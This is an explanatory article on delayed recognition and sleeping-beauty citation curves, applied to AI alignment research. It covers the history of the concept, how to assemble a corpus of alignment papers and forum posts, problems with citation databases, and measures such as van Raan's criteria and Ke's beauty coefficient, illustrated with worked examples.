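# Delayed Recognition and Citation Trajectories in AI Alignment Research

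## What citation curves and delayed recognition are

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. It appears in conference papers, preprints (papers posted online before peer review), reports from the laboratories that build the systems, and posts on internet forums. As in other fields, the easiest measure of a work is the number of later works that cite it, but this count can be misleading for a long time. In older sciences, some papers received almost no citations for decades and then became central. Specialists in scientometrics, the quantitative study of research literature, have developed ways to find such papers.

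A citation is an entry in one work's reference list that points to an earlier work. It doesn't show why the author listed the earlier work, and the author may have built on it, attacked it, or copied the reference from someone else's list. Citations also miss any influence the author doesn't list. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, counted the citations to an essay by Eugene Garfield, the creator of the Science Citation Index, and found later pieces in which Garfield discussed the same idea without listing the essay. Under the standard rule, those pieces do not count as citing it.

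A citation curve shows how many citations a paper receives each year after publication. An ordinary paper's citations might rise for a few years, peak, and then decline, as in 2, 9, 14, 11, 7, 4, 2. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences and found that the vast majority had a single early peak. Of the papers whose decline they measured, about 86 percent had dropped below half their peak rate by 2011, when the data ended.

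The usual explanation of citation curves combines cumulative advantage, in which a paper's chance of a new citation grows with the number it already has, with ageing, which lowers that chance over time. In these models, papers cited early keep a lasting lead, and a paper with no citations in its first years should never gather many. Ke and colleagues point out that the models of the time could not predict the papers that gathered many citations after such a start.

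A paper has delayed recognition when it receives little attention for a long time and then a marked rise in attention. A paper whose citation curve shows this pattern strongly is called a sleeping beauty, and the later paper or event credited with drawing attention to it is called the prince.

The best-known case dates from 1935, when Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen asked whether quantum mechanics describes physical reality completely. The theory implied that two particles that had interacted stay linked, so that measuring one affects the other at any distance, and Einstein took this as a sign that the theory was incomplete. Ke and colleagues rank the paper 14th among the sleeping beauties in their data and date its awakening to 1994, 59 years after publication. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023), in the magazine Works in Progress, attributes the delay to equipment.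 John Bell showed in 1964 that Einstein's view had testable consequences, and John Clauser and colleagues put them in a form better suited to experiment in 1969, but conclusive experiments required the laser physics of the early 1980s. The article dates the rise in citations to the late 1980s, while Ke and colleagues calculate the 1994 date from the shape of the citation curve. It is unclear whether Bell or the experimenters should count as the prince.

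Other cases have a clearer prince. Philip Wallace's 1947 paper on the electronic structure of a single layer of graphite lay dormant for 56 years, until Andrei Geim and Konstantin Novoselov learned to make such layers, now known as graphene (*Kissed by a prince*, Physics Today, 2015). The most extreme case Anthony van Raan found in *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a family of theories in fundamental physics. It received no citations for ten years, then 64 in the next four. The prince was a 1995 paper by the string theorist Joseph Polchinski, who had rediscovered the phenomenon independently before a colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara.

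Delayed recognition often comes from outside a paper's own field. Among the 1,000 most extreme sleeping beauties that Ke and colleagues identified, about 80 percent received at least three quarters of their citations from papers in other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 anthropological study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for about thirty years, until physicists and computer scientists who study networks adopted his data as a standard test.

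### From premature discovery to sleeping beauties

The idea predates the fairy-tale names. In 1972 the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent asked in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* whether calling a discovery "ahead of its time" means anything more than that it was ignored. A reader had complained that Stent's history of molecular genetics left out Oswald Avery, who showed in 1944 that DNA is the hereditary material. Stent admitted the omission but argued that the field had not grown from Avery's proof, because for years geneticists could do little with it. At a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one of twenty essayists gave Avery's discovery more than a passing mention.

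Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to what the field generally accepts, a criterion that does not depend on the neglect itself. In 1944 chemists still thought DNA was a chain that monotonously repeated the same four units, and such a chain could not carry hereditary information. Erwin Chargaff had overturned that view by 1950. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase showed that a virus infecting a bacterium injects mainly its DNA, and this affected geneticists' thinking immediately.

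Stent could apply the criterion to work of his own day because it doesn't require hindsight. His example was a set of experiments in which researchers claimed to transfer a memory from a trained animal to an untrained one by injecting an extract of tissue. Few neurophysiologists had bothered to check them, and Stent thought this was because nothing in the accepted picture of the brain allowed for such a result. He also said that the experiments were hard to repeat and might well be wrong. He did not mean "premature" as praise, and according to the publisher's summary of *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later UC Press book on his proposal, he even thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims.

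In 1970, Garfield disputed the common belief that biologists simply overlooked Gregor Mendel's work on heredity. He first used the term "delayed recognition" in 1980, and from 1989 he asked readers of his magazine *Current Contents* to send in cases. In *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy*, Garfield (1990) proposed a numerical test that required a paper to have ten or fewer citations a year at age ten and at least ten times as many at age twenty. About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers in his index met it. One was Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on the receptors through which adrenaline acts, which averaged 8 citations a year for a decade and reached 134 in 1967. Ahlquist recalled that one journal had rejected the paper and that it got into another through a friendship.

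Garfield later became sceptical of delayed recognition. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) searched the 450,000 papers in the 1980 edition of Garfield's citation index for those that drew few citations for five years and many over the following fifteen. They found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000, and concluded that nearly all significant research gathers its citations within three to five years.

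Van Raan's paper came out in the same year and gave the subject the names it now has. He worked on research evaluation at Leiden University, where scientists under assessment would sometimes explain a poorly cited paper by saying that it was ahead of its time. He called this the "Mendel syndrome" and wanted to know how often such a claim could be true. His answer was also "rarely", but he found more cases the milder the delay he accepted, with no gap between the mild and the extreme. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) later found about a million physics papers that had drawn at most one citation a year for a decade, of which 389 drew at least five a year over the next decade. Ke and colleagues also found a continuous range, but concluded from it that sleeping beauties are not exceptional.

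The two sides agree about the data more than the titles of their papers suggest. Strong delay is uncommon, mild delay is fairly common, and any percentage depends on the chosen cut-off. The 2004 figure of 60 papers is also limited because Glänzel and Garfield followed each paper for only twenty years. By that rule, the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen paper would have counted as permanently overlooked by physicists.

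### The reception of Garfield's own paper

Garfield's 1980 essay, which introduced the term "delayed recognition", may itself be an example. Mir and Ausloos pooled three citation databases and Garfield's own online library and found 234 citations, 20 of them from Garfield himself. Between 1980 and 1993 he cited the essay 19 times, and everyone else together cited it 5 times. By the end of 2004 other people had cited it 10 times, or 0.4 times a year, and until 2002 they had never cited it more than once in a year. Citations then rose, with 3, 7, 7 and 3 in the years 2007 to 2010 and peaks of 19 in 2018 and 2023.

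Mir and Ausloos name van Raan's 2004 paper as the prince, although it does not cite Garfield's essay. Their evidence is that 141 of the 187 later citations to Garfield come from papers that also cite van Raan. People probably came to the subject through van Raan and picked up Garfield as background. Van Raan's paper was recognized quickly, with 14 citations in its second year and 262 by 2015, more in eleven years than Garfield's essay received in forty-five.

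The essay is a less clear case of a sleeping beauty than Mir and Ausloos suggest. They call its awakening "feeble", and its 20 citations in four years are one short of the lowest band that van Raan tabulated in 2004. It also fails Garfield's own test, since its citations never came near a tenfold rise by age twenty. Garfield published it in his own magazine, *Current Contents*, which had no peer review and which databases index badly, and this may explain part of the lack of citations. One database credited a single editorial about a new office building with all the citations to 52 articles from 1980. Much alignment research also appears outside peer-reviewed journals, so any low citation count there may mean either that people ignored the work or that the database missed their citations.

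### Attention, use and importance

"Recognition" can mean attention, use or importance, which don't always occur together. Attention is measured by citations. Use means that other people build on the work by running the method, extending the proof or designing the next experiment around the result. Importance means that people later judge the work valuable, through a survey, a vote or a prize.

Statistics has the clearest examples of methods that people used for decades without citing the papers that introduced them. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper introduced what became principal component analysis, a way to reduce many variables to a few. It ranks sixth on Ke and colleagues' list of the most extreme sleeping beauties, with an awakening in 2002. As Works in Progress points out, every basic statistics course already taught the technique by then, so the awakening was not a rediscovery. The same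 is true of Ronald Fisher's exact test, which has a similar citation curve.

Garfield's 1955 paper proposing a citation index for science is an odd example of delayed recognition. It received few citations for almost fifty years, even though Garfield had built the index and was using it in his own essays by 1970. When the citations came, around 2000, many were from papers about the journal impact factor, which rates journals by how often their articles are cited. Late citations like these are weak evidence of when an idea became useful or which part of it did.

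Stent said that geneticists had noticed Avery's discovery and did not think it unimportant. They discussed it widely but did not build on it. Thomas Anderson had a similar experience with a method for preparing electron microscope specimens, which he published in 1951. In a comment that Garfield reprints, he recalled that everyone knew about the method because he had shown the pictures at meetings in America and Europe. Microscopists adopted it only in the late 1960s, once scanning electron microscopes had become practical, and the paper's annual citations first exceeded ten in its nineteenth year.

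Sometimes all three come late, at about the same time. In 1911 Peyton Rous reported that an extract from a chicken's tumour, filtered to remove cells and bacteria, caused cancer in a healthy chicken. The cause was a virus he could not isolate. Recognition began after 1951, when other researchers isolated a virus that causes leukaemia in mice, and Rous received the Nobel Prize in 1966. Most people think of this pattern when they hear "sleeping beauty", and a citation curve alone is not enough to distinguish it from Pearson's.

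A funder deciding in 2026 whether to renew support for alignment work from 2023 or 2024 has only two or three points on each paper's citation curve. If those points are near zero, the safest forecast is that citations will stay near zero. Glänzel and Garfield found that a paper with no citations after three to five years is unlikely ever to get any. But funders usually want to know whether other researchers can build on the work and whether people will later be glad that someone did it. Early citation counts are weak evidence of either. For example, they don't distinguish a method that is widely used but uncited from one that nobody uses.

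A funder can find out some of this before any citations appear, for example by asking whether other groups already use a technique. A funder can also apply Stent's criterion at the time: if a result has no simple connection to what the field accepts, a lack of citations is expected whether the result is right or wrong. The lack of citations is then no reason to dismiss the work, but the criterion gives no reason to believe it either. A genetics funder deciding in 1947, three years after Avery's paper and five years before Hershey and Chase ran their experiment, would have found that people talked about Avery's result but did not build on it.

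## How to choose the papers and collect their citations

Alignment research has no equivalent of the index of physics journals that let Van Raan search for sleeping beauties in physics. Anyone who wants to measure delay in alignment research must first assemble a corpus, the set of papers and posts to follow, and then find citation data for it. They must decide what counts as alignment work, which formats to include, which citation database to use and how to date each work. A poor choice can hide a real sleeping beauty or produce a false one, and later calculations won't correct the error.

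### What counts as alignment work

Researchers disagree about which work belongs to the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts 69,290 conference papers by topic. Its safety class covers work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Truthfulness, reliability and explainability form a separate class, which AI ethics and AI safety researchers both consider part of their field. Older safety agendas also included robustness, meaning how well a system handles unusual or hostile inputs.

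In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) covered a much wider range of topics, including fairness, privacy and explainable AI. They wrote keyword queries for Scopus, a subscription database, and adjusted them until about 90 percent of the results they sampled were on topic. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical safety papers in their results, and fuzzy systems, an older branch of AI, were among the most common techniques. Much of this work probably has little to do with making advanced AI pursue what people intend.

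The 90 percent figure also doesn't cover the papers the queries missed. Juric and colleagues dropped verification, the attempt to prove that a system stays within set bounds, from their search because no query gave clean results. A paper written before the field had a name for the problem it addresses won't contain the search terms, and it is a good candidate for a sleeping beauty.

The definition of alignment research also affects whether a paper's recognition looks delayed. Suppose a paper on fooling image classifiers gets a thousand citations from computer-vision researchers in three years, but alignment researchers don't cite it until year eight. The paper was recognized early if a study counts all citations, but late if it counts only those from alignment research. A study should report both counts.

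### Selecting by motivation

In 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society drastically. They wanted to help donors assess safety organisations. They included a paper if concern about such AI had motivated it and its contents were relevant to the problem, even if it never mentioned the subject. They excluded papers that someone would probably have written without that concern.

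They found papers by asking safety organisations for lists of their output and by working through existing reviews and bibliographies. They aimed to include nearly all the formal papers that 17 organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items. About 570 more items came from earlier years, other authors and less formal formats.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, objected that the result depended too much on affiliation. The database included AugMix, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, but left out a paper on common image corruptions from the same year with the same first author. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He expected the bias to affect junior PhD students most.

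Riedel replied that the database favoured safety organisations, including small ones, rather than large organisations. He and Deibel had no efficient way to track unaffiliated researchers. He also considered the Hendrycks papers borderline because he thought they would exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI. He added the missing paper but expected a later review to remove it.

Steinhardt then asked about neural network verification. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had written an early paper that drew many academics into the field, and Riedel was inclined to leave it out as ordinary machine learning. Steinhardt thought that if a small team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment organisation, had tried the same thing and attracted no academic interest, its papers would have qualified. Riedel answered that those papers should not qualify either. Steinhardt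 proposed that the database at least include early work that had opened an important line of research. Riedel liked the idea but said that, as a layman, he couldn't tell which papers were notable.

Steinhardt was right about the bias, but his remedy would make the corpus unsuitable for studying delayed recognition. Admitting papers because they later opened an important line of research would include those that eventually succeeded and exclude similar papers that have not yet been recognized, making recognition look more common than it is. Riedel and Deibel's rule avoids this in principle, because someone could apply it on the day a paper appears.

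The database has a similar problem with web posts, which had to be somewhat well known in the community to be included. A 2018 post that everyone had ignored would not have qualified in 2020, and if it became central in 2024, the database would have no record of the delay.

The database also can't supply citation curves, because Riedel and Deibel took only totals from Google Scholar, without the dates of individual citations. They also warned readers against relying on the totals. They wrote that citations show, at best, how much discussion a paper has had, which is a poor measure of importance for much the same reasons that the most discussed topics on Twitter are not the most important.

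### Collecting papers and forum posts together

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected all the alignment research they could find, in any format, for *Understanding AI alignment research*. Much of it came from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site that opened in 2018. By their counts, the collection breaks down as follows, excluding the unrelated texts they gathered for comparison.

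| Format | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | 35% |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | 22% |
| Papers on the preprint server arXiv | 707 | 12% |
| Wiki entries | 582 | 10% |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 | 8% |
| Newsletter summaries of other articles | 420 | 7% |
| Reports and papers not on arXiv | 372 | 6% |
| Books | 23 | under 1% |

The items are not equal units, since a blog post may hold one idea and a newsletter entry may summarise a paper that is already in the set. Still, a corpus of preprints alone would leave out most of this material and over-represent applied work, since Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tends to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. Using only preprints could also distort an idea's history. If an idea circulates in posts for three years before it appears in a paper, and the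 paper is cited widely at once, the study will record quick success and miss the earlier years.

The forum part of this corpus is useful for measuring delay because it includes posts that nobody noticed as well as famous ones. Kirchner and colleagues took every post except event announcements. However, the forum's curators still decided what appeared on the forum.

The preprint part of the collection began with Riedel and Deibel's list, so it has some of that list's gaps. Kirchner and colleagues added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches, but the number of preprints still fell steeply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising. They suspected they were missing recent papers and trained a classifier to find them, using the 707 alignment papers as positive examples and 1,679 papers that those 707 cited but that were not in the collection as negative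 examples.

The classifier reached an AUC of 0.75, so given an alignment paper and another paper, it scores the alignment paper higher about three times in four. Running it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and keeping everything that scored above 75 percent added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number. At that AUC, many of the added papers are probably off topic.

The negative examples are a bigger problem for a study of delay. If a paper from control theory or economics went unnoticed until alignment researchers began to cite it, it would enter the training data as a negative example, and the classifier would learn to reject papers like it. Ke and colleagues found that the most extreme sleeping beauties get most of their citations from other disciplines, so the classifier could remove some of the most interesting cases.

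### Following references with a language model

A newcomer to the field posted a third kind of corpus on the forum LessWrong in 2026. They first asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find as many AI safety papers and existing lists of them as it could, which gave about 350 papers. They then gathered every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000 in all. Claude read, summarised and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, all from 2020 or later.

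This method selects papers by the references they give, so it can include a paper that nobody has cited. It is therefore better than the other two methods at finding neglected preprints by people who already knew the field. For example, it would find a student's 2023 paper that cited three well-known safety papers, even if nobody ever cited the student's paper.

Collecting papers that cite the starting papers will miss authors who reached the same questions without reading those papers. It also favours recent work, because a 2020 paper can't cite a starting paper from 2023. The database's creator expects gaps especially in 2020 and 2021, and says that blog posts and other work outside arXiv are underrepresented.

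A researcher could recover some works that the first search missed by adding the older works that papers in the corpus cite. These additions need a separate label because they are in the corpus only because someone eventually cited them. A researcher can use them to show that long delays happen, but not to estimate how often.

Choosing papers is easier in AI ethics than in AI safety. For its ethics corpus, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) takes all 1,775 papers from the proceedings of the field's two largest conferences, which avoids having to judge which papers matter. Its safety corpus of 1,780 papers took much more judgement, because it extends an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual authors identified by previous surveys. A neglected paper by someone outside those 35 could get in only through the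 peer-reviewed collection.

### Which citation database to use

Citation counts differ noticeably between databases. *Do Citations and Readership Identify Seminal Publications?* (2018) found higher counts in Google Scholar than in Web of Science, a long-established subscription index, and attributed the difference to Google Scholar's wider coverage. A database may also list several versions of a paper as separate records and split the citations among them.

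Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, credit OpenAlex, a free and open database, with helping to make conference papers a reliable basis for citation studies. But OpenAlex can still undercount citations, and by more for some companies than others. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compared it with Semantic Scholar, another free database, on 42,255 papers from companies. Semantic Scholar's counts were 1.9 times as high on average, but the ratio was 1.6 for IBM, 3.6 for DeepMind and 4.2 for OpenAI. A ranking by OpenAlex citations would therefore have placed DeepMind and OpenAI papers too low relative to the rest, unless Semantic Scholar's counts were wrong, for example because it counted the same citation twice. The comparison also leaves out papers with no citations in OpenAlex, which matter most for a study of delayed recognition.

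Other databases have different faults. *Do Citations and Readership Identify Seminal Publications?* reports that Web of Science did not contain the 2012 paper by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues that set off the deep learning boom. *MasterSet* (2026) checked Semantic Scholar against the official proceedings of four large AI conferences and found missing and spurious papers in every year tested. The errors were larger for big and recent conferences.

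OpenAlex is probably the most practical source for citation curves, because it's free and anyone can retrieve the citing works with their dates. Its ready-made yearly counts are less suitable. According to *Attributes*, OpenAlex's guide to its data fields, these counts cover only the last ten years and omit years with no citations. The ten-year limit removes the beginning of an older paper's curve, where its neglect would show. One user quoted in *Total works and cites don't match sums in counts by year* (2025), a thread in OpenAlex's user group, got yearly counts that added up to 1,178 against a total of 1,311.

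The omitted years can also hide a long sleep within the ten-year window. Suppose OpenAlex returns 1 citation in 2018, 2 in 2022, 15 in 2024 and 30 in 2025 for a 2017 paper. A program that treats these as consecutive years will produce the curve 1, 2, 15, 30, a quick and steady rise. With the zeros restored, the curve from 2017 is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 15, 30, and the paper had three citations in its first seven years.

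Missing years can safely be counted as zero here because OpenAlex documents that it leaves out years with no citations. This may not be safe with Google Scholar. *Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories* (Papa, 2026) examined 595 publications from one researcher's Google Scholar profile and pointed out that a missing year might mean no citations, a failed download or incomplete coverage. Papa could compute the latest growth in citations for 196 publications using only the years with recorded counts, and for 490 when every missing year was treated as zero.

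The choice of how to fill blank years also changed which publications ranked highest. When Papa ranked them by acceleration, a measure of how fast citations were picking up, the two top-50 lists shared only 36 entries. When they were ranked by "revival", a measure of renewed interest in older publications, the two top-ten lists shared eight. These results come from a single profile, so other researchers' lists may be more or less stable. Still, studies should report how they filled blank years, since the choice can change two of the ten leading candidates for late recognition.

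*Walden* (2026) describes a November 2025 rebuild that improved OpenAlex's coverage of references, and three more updates in January and February 2026. The rebuild also added about 190 million works, mostly datasets and records from single repositories, which OpenAlex leaves out of searches by default. The gaps that researchers measured in 2023 may therefore have narrowed. A paper's citations may also seem to jump between two downloads because the database improved, which is a good reason to take the whole curve from one download.

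### Versions and dates

A work may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. In *Who is leading in AI?*, 14 percent of the initial OpenAlex records were duplicates with matching titles. The study kept only the most-cited copy, which is reasonable for comparing companies but omits citations that belong in a citation curve. Suppose 40 works cite the preprint and 25 cite the published version, including 10 that cite both. Keeping the larger record gives 40 citations, and adding the two gives 65. Pooling the citing works and counting each one once gives the correct figure of 55.

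Automatic matching won't find every pair of records for the same paper. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, shows a *Nature* article with two unlinked records, one of which lists the medical index PubMed as the main source.

Multiple versions also make a paper harder to date. OpenAlex dates a work by its main version, usually the one closest to final publication, even if a preprint came out years earlier. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, was available by 2017 and came out in a journal in 2020. If its citations had started to climb in 2022, the delay would be five years from the preprint but two from the journal article. *Who is leading in AI?* found an OpenAlex record for a 2017 journal version of Krizhevsky's 2012 paper, with 18,199 citations. Anyone who relied on that record would date the work five years late.

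Riedel and Deibel dated preprints by first appearance but switched to the formal publication date once a paper had one. They admitted that this makes it hard to judge whether a paper has many citations for its age. The date of the first public version is better for a study of delay, because other researchers could read and cite the work from then on. Finding that date takes manual work for papers that first appeared on a laboratory's website.

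### Forum posts and pingbacks

Citation databases record citations to and from forum posts poorly. When a post cites a paper, the database usually has no record of the post, so it doesn't count the citation. A paper's reference to a post may also be missing, because OpenAlex keeps only references to works that it indexes. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) explains this rule and also found that OpenAlex omits some references to works it does index. These made up 39 percent of the missing references in a small sample.

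Research papers that first appear as web pages have a similar problem. Transformer Circuits is a website for research on the inner workings of neural networks. A former member of its team remarked, in the discussion of the Claude-read database, that the arXiv copies of its papers have almost no citations. Presumably people cite the web pages instead. A study that used only the arXiv records would list some well-known work as neglected.

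For posts, links from later LessWrong posts could substitute for citations. LessWrong lists these links, which it calls pingbacks, under each post. This method also covers Alignment Forum posts, since they appear on LessWrong. Each linking post has a date, so a researcher can count the links by year and plot a curve like a citation curve.

Pingbacks are weaker evidence than citations, though. They leave out links from preprints and other websites, so a post that influenced academics but not forum members will seem neglected. Writers also often mention a familiar idea by name without linking to its source. An author who publishes a series of ten posts and links each later post to the first gives the first post nine pingbacks before anyone else responds, much as Garfield supplied most of the early citations to his own essay. Authors can also edit old posts, so a link may be newer than the post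 that contains it.

Pingbacks take less effort than formal citations and reviewers don't check them, so it's better to plot the two as separate curves. It's also better to exclude authors' links to their own posts. If a post has many early pingbacks but its citations come years later, forum members noticed it before academic authors did. The case that a post was neglected is stronger if both curves stay flat for years.

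### A checklist for a defensible corpus

- Write down the definition of alignment work before looking at any citation counts, and judge each work only on what a reader could have known when it appeared.
- Include at least one source that takes everything, such as all posts on a forum or all papers at a workshop, so that ignored work has a way in.
- Label works that entered the corpus because later papers cited them, and leave them out when estimating how common delay is.
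- Ask a second person to classify a sample of the rejected works as well as the accepted ones.
- Date each work by its first public version, pool the works that cite any version, and count each citing work once.
- Build yearly counts from the dated list of citing works, and state how you treated missing years.
- Keep pingbacks and citations apart.
- Check the apparent sleeping beauties in a second database, and look by hand for missing versions before calling any of them neglected.
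- Save the raw data with the date of download.

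## How to measure how late recognition came

A researcher with a dated list of citing works for every paper in a corpus can plot the citation curves and pick out by eye the papers whose citations rose late. This is practical for fifty papers but not for five thousand, and two people may disagree about whether a paper was neglected for four years or seven. Numerical measures avoid these problems, but different measures can identify different papers as having had delayed recognition. Some depend on thresholds that someone has to choose, and others don't account for how many citations a paper received during its supposed neglect.

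### Van Raan's three criteria

In 2004, van Raan described sleeping beauties by the length and depth of their sleep and the intensity of their awakening. The length is the number of years with few citations, and the depth is the average number of citations per year during that time. Sleep is deep if a paper averages at most one citation a year, and less deep if it averages between one and two. The intensity is the number of citations per year over the four years after the sleep ends.

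These criteria are easy to apply and to check, but the results depend heavily on the thresholds. For his 2015 study, van Raan searched a citation database with 72 combinations of settings, leaving out authors' citations to their own work during the sleep. For physics papers that slept for ten years, with the awakening measured over the next ten, he found these numbers of sleeping beauties:

| Most citations a year while asleep | At least 5 a year afterwards | At least 10 | At least 20 | At least 50 |
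|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 389 | 41 | 7 | 0 |

Physics therefore has 389, 7 or no sleeping beauties, depending on the settings, and the data give no reason to prefer one count over the others.

The effect of one threshold also depends on the others. Ye and Bornmann (2016), in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*, reproduce a formula that van Raan fitted to his 2004 counts. It makes the number of sleeping beauties proportional to

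s^(−2.7) × d^(2.5) × w^(−6.6),

where s is the length of sleep, d is the citation rate during sleep, and w is the rate after awakening. By this formula, doubling the required rate after awakening should leave about one paper in 97. In the 2015 physics data, raising the requirement from 5 to 10 citations a year cut the number from 871 to 20 when van Raan measured the awakening over two years, and from 389 to 41 when he measured it over ten. The drop was about 44-fold in the first case and less than 10-fold in the second.

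Fixed periods can also misdate an awakening. A 1994 paper by Takeda and Shiraishi, on flat honeycomb sheets of silicon atoms, slept for almost fifteen years. Van Raan's search still found it with the sleep set to ten years, because enough citations came at the end of the second decade to raise the average for the whole decade. A reader who knew only that the paper met the ten-year criterion would date its awakening several years too early.

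Long periods are a bigger problem for alignment research. With data through 2025, a search that requires ten years of sleep and ten of awakening can't find papers published after 2006. Van Raan's shortest setting, five years of sleep and two of awakening, allows papers published as late as 2019. That is more useful, but it still excludes most of the field's recent work.

### The beauty coefficient

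Ke and colleagues designed their beauty coefficient, B, to work for any paper without thresholds for sleep or awakening. It compares a paper's yearly citation curve with a straight line from the curve's first year to its peak. The curve follows the line if citations grow by the same amount every year until the peak, and lies well below it if the paper is rarely cited for years before citations rise sharply.

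Let c(t) be the number of citations in year t after publication, with the publication year as year 0, and let m be the year with the most citations. The height of the line in year t is

L(t) = c(0) + [c(m) − c(0)] × t / m.

For each year up to the peak, subtract the actual count from the height of the line, then divide the result by the actual count, or by 1 if the count is zero. B is the sum of these values:

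B = Σ [L(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)), for t = 0, 1, …, m.

B divides each year's shortfall in citations by the number of citations the paper received that year, then adds up the results for the years before the peak. The division gives more weight to years with few citations, so a shortfall of 30 adds 30 to B in a year with one citation but only 3 in a year with ten. For years with no citations, the divisor is 1 to avoid dividing by zero.

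Suppose an invented paper receives 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 10, 40 and 60 citations in its first eight calendar years, numbered 0 to 7. Citations peak at 60 in year 7, so the line from year 0 to the peak rises by 60/7, or about 8.57, citations each year.

| Year | Citations | Line | Shortfall | Shortfall ÷ max(1, citations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 17.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
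| 3 | 2 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 34.3 | 32.3 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 42.9 | 32.9 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 40 | 51.4 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 60 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column adds up to a B of about 55.3. Years 1 to 4 account for 51.7 of this, even though the shortfall was largest in year 5.

B is 0 for a paper whose citations grow in a straight line or peak in the year it appears, and negative for one that gathers citations faster than the line. B doesn't count citations after the peak, so it doesn't distinguish a paper that people cite for another thirty years from one they stop citing the next year.

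B also depends heavily on the peak, because the peak sets the slope of the line used for every earlier year. If the invented paper had received 120 citations in year 7 instead of 60, its B would be about 116.6, even with the same citations in its first seven years. A single conference that produced dozens of papers on the same topic could have this effect.

### The awakening year

Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year when the curve is furthest from the line. They measure the distance at a right angle to the line:

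d(t) = |[c(m) − c(0)] × t − m × c(t) + m × c(0)| / √([c(m) − c(0)]² + m²).

The awakening year is the year with the largest gap between L(t) and c(t), because the top of the fraction equals m times that gap and the bottom is the same in every year. The fourth column of the table lists the gaps. For the invented paper, the awakening year is year 5, when the gap was 32.9, compared with 32.3 in year 4.

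That margin is narrow, since with 11 citations in year 5 instead of 10, the shortfall would have been 31.9 and the awakening would have moved to year 4. Database errors of one citation are common, so it would be unwise to base an argument on a one-year difference in awakening dates. The formula also measures the size of the gap between the curve and the line without regard to which is higher. For a paper with a negative B, it can therefore pick the year of an early surge, so it only makes sense for papers whose recognition was delayed.

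Papers whose citations peak several times need another adjustment. In *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017) found that the formula often dated the awakening of such papers to a dip after the first peak. They got more sensible dates by drawing the line to the first peak instead of the highest one.

### Why B needs a measure of depth

Suppose that a second invented paper gets ten times as many citations every year: 0, 10, 10, 20, 20, 100, 400 and 600. B is again 55.3, because the shortfalls and the counts that divide them are both ten times as large. The awakening year is also the same. But few authors would say that a paper with 20 citations in its fourth year had been ignored, since it was already respected before it became famous.

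Van Raan's depth criterion distinguishes the two papers. In years 0 to 4, the first averaged 1.2 citations a year, which counts as a less deep sleep, while the second averaged 12, too many to count as asleep. A study should report the average number of early citations alongside B, or set a limit on it before calling a paper a sleeping beauty. Setting a limit brings back an arbitrary threshold, but readers can see it and try another.

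The two values of B match exactly because each paper had at least one citation in every year after year 0. In a year with no citations, the shortfall is divided by 1 however large the peak is. If both papers had gone uncited in year 2, that year would have added 17.1 to the first paper's B and 171 to the second's. Uncited years therefore raise B more for papers with higher peaks. The choice of database also matters more in those years. If a paper had two citations in a given year and the database missed both, that year's contribution to B would more than double.

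### What Ke and colleagues found

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers in Web of Science and 384,649 in the journals of the American Physical Society. They included only papers with at least one citation, which left out about 12.8 million of the 35.2 million papers in their Web of Science data. Most papers that were never recognized are among those 12.8 million, so the results show how recognition was spread over time among cited papers, but don't show how likely an uncited paper is to be recognized.

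The values of B ran from about −12 to 11,600, with no natural cut-off. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption (the way dissolved substances stick to surfaces) had the highest value, and its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. The Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen paper had a B of 2,258. A paper needed a B of about 33 to be in the top 1 percent and about 318 to be in the top 1,000, so raising the threshold roughly tenfold left only about 1 in 220 of the papers.

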